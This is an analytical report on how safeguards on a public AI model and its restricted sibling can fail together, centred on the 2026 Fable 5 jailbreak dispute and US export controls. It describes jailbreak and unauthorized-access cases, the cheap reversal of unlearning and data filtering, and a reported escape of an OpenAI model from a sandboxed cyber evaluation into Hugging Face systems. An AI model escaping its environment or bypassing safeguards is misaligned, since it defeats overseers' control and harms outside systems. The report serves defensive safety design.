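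The account of how the unauthorized group got in and what it did with the model comes from Bloomberg, and Anthropic confirmed much less. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's environment. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson also said the breach stayed within the supplier's environment and affected no Anthropic systems.

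If that account is right, the group needed no jailbreak and never went through Anthropic's vetting of Glasswing members, because it never applied. An unguessable address would have slowed the group down, but one of its members with a contractor's access might have found the model anyway. When suppliers and customers can reach the same model, checks on both matter equally.

Theft of the weights would be the most lasting failure. Anthropic would have no account to close and no record of the thief's later requests. External classifiers would not run on the stolen copy, and the thief could remove its refusals with further training.

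### What these failures share with a jailbreak

Most failures of identity checks and account controls have little in common with a jailbreak. A safety classifier evaluates text, while a login system checks credentials, so no set of inputs is difficult for both. Discovering how to disguise a harmful request doesn't reveal anything about a vetted analyst's password. The repairs also differ, since retraining a classifier doesn't revoke a stolen key.

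Safeguards on the public and restricted variants can still fail from a shared cause in a few ways, one of which is staff misconduct. An employee or contractor who knows how the classifiers work and also has access to the restricted variant could misuse or sell both. A person with only one of these is less dangerous, so a developer can make correlated failures less likely by assigning the two jobs to different people.

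The account system is another possible source of correlated failure because it determines which safeguards the software around the model applies to each customer. If a fault gave ordinary accounts the settings meant for users of the restricted variant, the public safeguards and access control would fail together, without a jailbreak or theft. Making standard safeguards the default, as OpenAI does, is a partial defence because a missing setting then leaves them on.

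The effect of such a fault depends on how many other failures must occur to cause a loss. In the earlier fault tree, adding an account fault with a probability of 0.001 raises the total risk only from 0.0298 to 0.0308. The fault matters much more in the earlier biology example, where an outsider must get into a separate restricted model and then defeat its remaining safeguards. If the fault both lets outsiders in and switches those safeguards off, the risk rises sixfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0012.

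Cloud partners are a third link between the variants, because the same platforms serve both. Amazon Bedrock, for example, does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic normally requires for the cyber programme. For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with a data retention exemption. A break-in at a cloud provider could also expose both variants and the records needed to investigate it.

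One route may also give access to several restricted models. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a person connected with the April group told Bloomberg the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The claim has only that one source, but it is plausible if a contractor's environment served more than one model.

### Large and American organisations

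Vetting can favour organisations that are already well protected. All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners were American, and most were very large. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the roughly 40 organisations given Mythos Preview with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help more than a technology company with its own security department does.

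Anthropic has since answered part of this objection. Individuals can get Mythos through Defense Access, and a small testing firm without an accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In August the company promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Independent researchers still can't get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red through the normal application process, even if they have a strong record.

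A company's size is also a poor guide to safety. A large company is easier to verify because it has audited certificates and public filings, but it has more employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal. The April group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a preference for large members would not have prevented it.

The objection based on nationality is harder to answer. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. In November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public-sector teams through a government cloud region that US citizens operate (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Specialized Access requires a joint review with the US government wherever the applicant is based.

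Organisations outside the US also have access. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than fifteen countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

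The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says location matters because of the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel a member to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable grounds for refusing some applicants, but they don't justify excluding every foreign hospital or power company. Fable, the public variant, has the same weights and is sold abroad, so such a rule keeps out honest foreign defenders while attackers in the same country can still try to jailbreak Fable.

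## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

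| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both variants | Open to the public | Open to Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Amazon calls officials about the bypass | No change | No change |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Still off | Returning to over 100 US organisations |
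| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Return announced | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Open worldwide | Open to approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### From release to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government did not object. Another person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

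Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios reported that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, but it did not describe their evidence. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke directly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests, though Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

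Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 pm call to take both variants down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

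### Why the order affected every user

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either variant, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as well as to customers abroad.

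The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it had to cut off Americans too. Its vetting of Mythos users didn't solve the problem, because it had approved whole organisations, and large ones employ people of many nationalities.

The legal basis was unusual. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a single company that it needs a licence (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. Other experts doubted that the power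 applied, because customers use AI models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access.

An export rule was also poorly suited to the reported danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept a jailbreakable Fable available to all US citizens, including criminals, while blocking hospitals and security teams in allied countries.

### What Amazon's researchers reported

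Most of what is publicly known about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic asked to review it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with a second request, which Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

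The exploit demonstration that Anthropic found in the report may be what Moussouris calls test scripts. A script that checks whether a fix works often has to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker can also use it as a starting point.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws shown in a demonstration it had seen, without needing a bypass. In fuller tests over the next two weeks, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 found the vulnerabilities described in the report, and all eight models that Anthropic tried reproduced the exploit demonstration.

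Amazon's researchers knew where the flaws were, and weaker models could find them too, so these tasks were too easy to show whether the technique could give users access to abilities that only Fable and Mythos have. Testing that would take harder tasks, on which Mythos succeeds and weaker models usually fail.

### The classifier update

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 69 tries for an even chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's monitoring may also detect repeated tries.

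When the classifier blocks a request, it is sent to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same exploit. For this technique, the update may therefore have had more effect on which model answers than on what a user can obtain.

Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against her first claim, at least for the technique in the report, and the extra false alarms support her second. Anthropic has allowed much of this work on Fable since September.

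### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account in a post on X on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks found it hard to understand how Anthropic could dismiss a jailbreak that allowed "operability of a cyber weapon" (New Kerala, 2026).

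Sacks was right that a broad enough jailbreak of Fable would release the abilities of Mythos. But he judged how serious this jailbreak was by what Mythos can do, while the dispute was about how many of those abilities the jailbreak had released.

Other officials focused on Anthropic's conduct. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is correct, the government might have accepted a voluntary suspension of Fable alone.

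In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could obtain the models, according to Reuters. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be true if he named the kind of risk that the export rules require but offered no evidence for it. The members of Congress asked him what facts supported that finding and whether other models had the same capability.

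Another possible reason was suspected Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. Albergotti could not establish how the group gained access or how the White House knew. Nolan summarises Semafor's reporting differently, as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. The failure would have been in the restricted variant's access control under Albergotti's version, but in the public variant's safeguards under Nolan's. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

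### The objections

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company wrote that developers could release almost no models if the government withdrew every one with a flaw like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

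Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but it has some support because GPT-5.5 could do the same work and stayed on the market. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, the government was mainly concerned about the capability behind Fable's safeguards, and the same kind of bypass would worry it much less on a weaker model.

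Moussouris thought the order was misguided because defenders need AI models to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She has relevant experience, including a seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic selected her, and she believed that no other outside expert had read the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Since they had not read the report, their letter is better evidence of how useful the models were to defenders than of how serious the bypass was.

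The table lists the main claims and the support for each.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 did work for Amazon's researchers that its safeguards normally block | Anthropic confirms it. Moussouris agrees on what the model did but doesn't consider it a bypass |
| The order covered both variants and all foreign nationals | Bloomberg and Reuters each saw the letter |
| Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable | Sacks says so. A source at Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
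| Someone could strip away Fable's guardrails | The NSA's view, as WIRED reported it, without technical findings |
| A China-linked group had access | One unnamed source, through Semafor |
| Weaker models could produce the same outputs | Anthropic's own tests |
| Fable's old and new safeguards are both "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's account of the view of researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department |

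The NSA and CAISI could both be correct, although their views seem to conflict. Safeguards can be unusually strong and still fail against a skilled team. The UK's AI Security Institute got some harmful answers from Fable 5 before the model was released.

### What the bypass showed about Mythos

The case involved very little *leakage*, on the public evidence, because weaker public models could do the same work.

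The question of transfer did not arise for cyber partners, because their version of Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to defeat. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how well Mythos 5's remaining safeguards work. The bypass might have transferred to the version planned for biology researchers, which was to keep the cyber classifiers.

No source reports *preparation*. Amazon's researchers had both variants and could have compared them to see what was missing from Fable's answers. But the technique was so simple that they would have needed little or no help from Mythos to find it.

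The *shared response*, in which one order removed both variants, is the only one of the four that clearly occurred on a large scale.

Another jailbreak claim from the same week may matter more for Mythos than for Fable. A person known as Pliny the Liberator said that Fable 5 had given useful information on several dangerous subjects. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general public information. The spokesperson added that the method coaxed the model past its own refusals but left the separate classifiers in place. If so, Anthropic had good reason to dismiss the claim for Fable, but the method still defeated refusal training, which Mythos shares through its weights. Amazon's technique is less relevant to the Mythos that cyber partners use, because it got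 past classifiers that their version doesn't have. The published answers suggest, however, that Pliny's jailbreak released little of value.

### Was suspending both variants justified?

The decision has to be judged on what officials could know on 12 June. They had Amazon's report, the NSA's opinion and calls from other companies. They also had reason to worry about access to restricted models, since outsiders had reached Mythos Preview in April. However, Anthropic was already saying that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, though its full comparison came later.

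A short suspension of Fable would have been defensible. The model had been public for three days, and if the technique had turned out to work broadly, more people could have used it each day the model stayed online. Officials also had no quick way to verify Anthropic's assurances, and the company had a strong reason to keep its new product running.

Testers could have reduced that uncertainty by using the Amazon technique on Fable in ten attempts at the Firefox exploit test. They would expect about nine successes, as with Mythos 5, if the technique released the whole capability, and about one if it released none and Fable performed like Opus 4.8. If they took five or more successes as a sign of full release, they would reach the wrong conclusion less than once in a thousand tests in either case, provided the attempts were independent. A partial release would take more attempts to detect.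 If the NSA ran such a test, its results might justify a stronger response than the public evidence does, but neither the administration nor the press reports described one.

The bypass gave no comparable reason to suspend Mythos. Mythos users already had Anthropic's permission to use the abilities it exposed, and jailbreaking Fable would not have helped an attacker get into a Mythos account. Evidence that a Chinese group had reached Mythos through a partner's account would have been a good reason to suspend that partner's access, or every partner's if nobody knew which account the group had used. However, that suspicion rests on one unnamed source. Repairing or withdrawing Fable, as Sacks asked, also would not have addressed such a breach.

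The order was also oddly selective if it was meant to contain dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic said all its other models remained available. If Anthropic was still offering Mythos Preview to partners, they could still use another model that was highly skilled at writing exploits.

The suspension was disruptive. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, according to Nolan. Defenders also lost access to Mythos, the stronger variant, for two weeks. A brief suspension could still have been a reasonable precaution despite this disruption, but the full length is hard to justify on the evidence now public, particularly for Mythos.

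### The restricted variant returned first

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

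Bringing back the variant with fewer safeguards first fits the fault tree for two variants with the same weights, because the reported failure was in Fable's public safeguards, while Mythos depends mainly on control over who can use it. Lutnick said his department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the model would reach people who should not have it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as finding "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners. In effect, the government accepted vetting as protection for the same weights it still considered too risky behind Fable's classifiers.

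The exemption for foreign employees also implies that nationality alone was not the danger. Foreign analysts at approved American companies could use Mythos again, even though Americans with ordinary accounts could not use Fable. An organisation's location did matter, however, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners at the end of the month.

If vetting was sufficient on 26 June, it may also have been sufficient on 12 June, and the listed organisations might never have needed to lose access. The government could answer that Anthropic made improvements between those dates. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Need may also explain why some organisations regained access first,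 since DW quotes Anthropic as saying that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Lutnick formally withdrew the controls on both variants on 30 June, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, cooperate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Fable returned on 1 July with the new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes added safeguards only for Fable, which is consistent with the bypass never having defeated any safeguards on Mythos.

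### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June the government and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one when it announced Fable's return, and in early July it published a fuller draft, the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale. Amazon, whose report had started the dispute, is one of the partners helping to develop it. The July draft appears to be the latest published version.

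Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools they already have? | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Success on the first or second try |
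| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A technique that is already public |

Assessors add the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak cannot be fixed soon or becomes worse when combined with another known flaw.

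*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack rates CJS-0.

The Amazon case would probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. Officials who believed that the technique released Mythos-level abilities would score capability gain high and continue to the other axes. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself, but both sides would have known that they needed to test how much capability the technique added.

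The rule about zero also makes the result sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. If assessors give the Amazon technique a 0 for capability gain, the other scores do not count and the total is 0. If they give it a 1, they might add 1 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 4 for discoverability, because the technique soon became public. The total would then be 8 out of 16, although the capability gain score differs by only one point.

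Each new model also raises the level of available tools, so a jailbreak of the next one may seem to add little by comparison. Many small gains could then add up to a large increase in what attackers can do without any single jailbreak receiving a high rating.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities. CVSS gave the industry a shared way to rate severity, but its basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system, and is far greater for an agent with access to a company's production systems than for a customer service chatbot. The article also questions whether developers should maintain a scale that rates their own models. The writer prefers an independent body such as OWASP, a software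 security organisation that is already developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, and discloses being a founding member of that project.

None of the four axes measures whether a jailbreak also works on a sibling variant. Breadth counts targets, tasks and kinds of attack, but not models. The four axes in CNAS's rival scheme have the same gap. However, CNAS also recommends that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry, which would include the sibling if testers had access to it.

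This omission could lead assessors to miss a serious problem. Suppose a jailbreak overcomes refusal training for ransomware requests, but Fable's classifiers still block every answer. Its capability gain on Fable is zero, so it rates CJS-0. On a version of Mythos without those classifiers, the same jailbreak could let a dishonest partner, or an intruder on a partner's account, obtain working ransomware.

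## Structuring tiered access to limit shared failures

A developer that reserves a capability for vetted users can leave it out of the public variant's weights, or keep it there and rely on safeguards to block it. Leaving it out prevents public users from reaching the capability through that variant, while safeguards make failures rarer, smaller or shorter.

### Leaving the capability out of the public variant

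Developers can stop a model from learning a subject by filtering it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those topics and no worse on unrelated tests.

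The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

Customers of a commercial service usually can't change a model's weights, so fine-tuning is a harsher test than most attackers could apply to a closed public variant. Supplying text in the prompt is a more practical attack, because any customer could do it. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

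Unlearning works on a finished model, so it takes far less compute than training a second one, but it is also easier to undo. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a standard unlearning method lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the score rose to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the loss. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough training settings.

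Filtering training data is more robust, especially when it is precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of only about 30.

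*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, restoring the lost performance took 2.09 million tokens of medical articles. This is about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone, but still a small amount of text.

An attacker with the weights could afford to reverse data filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data and then restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Obtaining that text may be harder, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology material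 they used came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects a closed public variant much better than it protects stolen weights.

It is less clear that filtering would work for exploits, because writing them draws on general programming skill that the public variant needs. Anthropic's Opus models give some indication. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training and describes Opus 5 as not specifically trained for cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 still found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one test, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it turned them into working exploits in only four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

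Withholding special training may therefore have limited exploit writing, but it didn't limit the search for flaws. The gap between the two models may also have other causes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training data. Opus 5 still blocks requests to generate exploits, according to SecurityWeek, so Anthropic isn't relying on withheld training alone. Withholding training may not limit capabilities in biology either. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, without explicit training on the task, could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models could.

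### Two variants from one training run

Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM, a method that produces several variants in one training run. It adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. The developer can then run the model with the module for vetted users and without it for everyone else.

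In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training text. Both methods resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens about equally well, whereas the same fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning. GRAM did better than filtering when only half of the training text had subject labels, probably because the modules absorbed much of the relevant unlabelled text.

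*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on a much smaller model. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after unlearning, but the method slowed general training by about 6%.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that four GRAM modules allow 16 versions of a model, but Anthropic has not used the method in any production model. Nobody knows whether later refusal training would weaken the separation, or how well the method would work for skills that overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Because the modules remain on the developer's servers, a thief could also copy them, or a fault in the account system could switch one on for the public.

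O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models, in which everyone uses the filtered model but only trusted users can connect it to a database of the sensitive material. This works better for providing facts than skills, and it fails if an untrusted user already has the material and can paste it into a prompt.

### Making the safeguards fail on different requests

If the public variant keeps the capability, leakage depends partly on how often the same jailbreak defeats both refusal training and the classifiers. In the earlier example, refusal training failed with probability 0.2 and the classifiers with probability 0.1. The chance that both failed was 0.042 with a beta factor of 0.3, and 0.02 if they were independent. Safeguards diverse enough to fail independently would therefore roughly halve the risk. Halving the classifiers' failure rate would reduce the risk almost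 as much, to 0.021, with the same beta factor, so a developer should compare the cost of diversity with the cost of better classifiers.

A developer can vary a classifier's base model, its training data or the team that builds it. The research on language models' errors and a test of safety classifiers both suggest that changing the supplier alone does little to limit shared failures. F5 Labs (2026) reports that an attack on models' moral judgement got past Google's ShieldGemma 96.3% of the time and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 88.6% of the time. If both screened the same prompts, at least 84.9% got past both.

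Nvidia's Aegis let through only 16.6% of the prompts in a defensive setting, because it put most of them in a category for doubtful cases. Standard lists of harmful content don't cover moral judgement, so ShieldGemma and Prompt-Guard-2 probably had the same gap in their specifications. A broader specification or a larger safety margin would probably have helped more than another base model.

Combining different kinds of safeguards looks more promising. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted some attacks better than either did alone. This result supports mixing methods but doesn't show how well two classifiers would complement each other.

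Where the developer places an extra classifier also matters. In the earlier two-stage example, 9.75% of harmful requests got through. Suppose the developer adds a third classifier that independently misses 20% of harmful requests. If it screens all traffic, the share that gets through falls to 1.95%. If it screens only what the probe flags, the share falls only to 5.95%, because the 5% of harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the new classifier.

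Diversity among classifiers also increases false alarms. If two classifiers each block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 2% if they make the same mistakes and 4% if their mistakes never overlap.

### Lifting safeguards one domain at a time

Anthropic's biology programme relaxes biology safeguards and keeps the cyber ones. This does not reduce leakage from Fable, but it limits what an intruder can get from one stolen account. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals a restricted account, and that half of the accounts allow restricted biology work while the other half allow exploit writing. The yearly chance that an intruder gains exploit writing through a stolen account is then about 0.5%, compared with 1% if every account allowed both.

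A jailbreak of Fable's cyber classifiers could still transfer to a biologist's account. The developer can make this less likely by making those classifiers stricter for biologists than for the public. Biologists rarely need help with exploits, so the added strictness would cause them few extra false alarms.

Separation by unlearning would be less reliable. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on either biology or cybersecurity could also restore unlearned knowledge of the other. A developer that let vetted biologists fine-tune such a model might therefore accidentally give them cyber capabilities. External classifiers avoid this problem because retraining the main model doesn't retrain them, although an activation probe might need adjustment.

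This structure mainly burdens people whose work spans two domains, such as a team securing laboratory equipment. The developer also has more configurations to test.

### Keeping accounts and systems separate

Separate credentials, servers and staff permissions make it less likely that one intrusion exposes both variants. Their main benefit is that an intruder who can't get into the restricted variant can't use it to develop attacks on the public one. The current login rules and vetting cover much of this, but the April intrusion reportedly came through a contractor's environment, so suppliers need the same separation.

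Even during testing, a developer has to control what a model with lifted safeguards can reach, as well as who can reach the model. According to F5 Labs, an OpenAI model with reduced refusals escaped from an internal cyber evaluation in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The environment should have had no internet access, but the model found a previously unknown flaw in the one permitted connection. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had affected outside systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left internet access on.

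Developers can keep monitoring the restricted variant even where they stop blocking requests. A classifier could log a vetted team's exploit requests without interrupting them, and reviewers could search the logs for attempts to develop jailbreaks of the public variant. The logs help most against stolen accounts, because use is likely to change suddenly after a theft.

Better user records can also let a developer cut off fewer people when it has to restrict several variants at once. If Anthropic had known the nationality of every Mythos user in June, it could have kept the restricted variant running for US citizens, though it would have had to collect more personal data.

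### Testing each jailbreak on both variants

Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A developer could test every reported attempt on each configuration of the restricted variant and publish the totals. The table uses the invented counts from earlier and adds a fourth for attempts that failed on both variants.

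| | Works on restricted variant | Fails on restricted variant |
|---|---|---|
| Works on public variant | 8 | 9 |
| Fails on public variant | 3 | 80 |

Nobody can tell whether the variants' safeguard failures are linked without data on the failed jailbreak attempts, which developers might leave out because they look uninteresting. Of the 100 attempts here, 17 worked on the public variant and 11 on the restricted one. If success on one variant were unrelated to success on the other, about 17 × 11 / 100 = 1.9 would have worked on both. Eight did, which is strong evidence of a link. If only five attempts had failed on both variants, there would have been 25 attempts in total and an expected overlap of 17 × 11 / 25 = 7.5, so the same eight shared jailbreaks would be about what chance predicts.

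The developer should publish a separate table for each safeguard that both variants run. The developer should also state how it chose the attempts, because including many that had no chance of succeeding on either variant would make the variants' failures look more correlated.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that an outside group can run the same attacks on several developers' models. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, based on defences that developers already use. FAR.AI could extend the tests to restricted variants if developers gave it access.

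Joint testing shows the developer which variant needs a repair and gives officials a reason to leave the other one running, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak by itself. The main risk is that publishing a count of jailbreaks reveals an unrepaired weakness, so the developer should wait to publish until it has fixed them or publish totals that cover a longer period.

### Setting responses in advance

Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak but doesn't prescribe a response for each variant. A developer could agree on rules for those responses with the government before a launch.

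| Finding | Public variant | Restricted variant |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass yields only what other available models can do | Patch in a routine update | No change |
| A narrow jailbreak yields a reserved capability | Patch urgently and send related requests to a weaker model | Test the jailbreak there and keep running if its safeguards hold |
| A jailbreak releases much of the reserved capability | Send the whole domain to a weaker model, and suspend if that fails | Keep running, with closer review of accounts |
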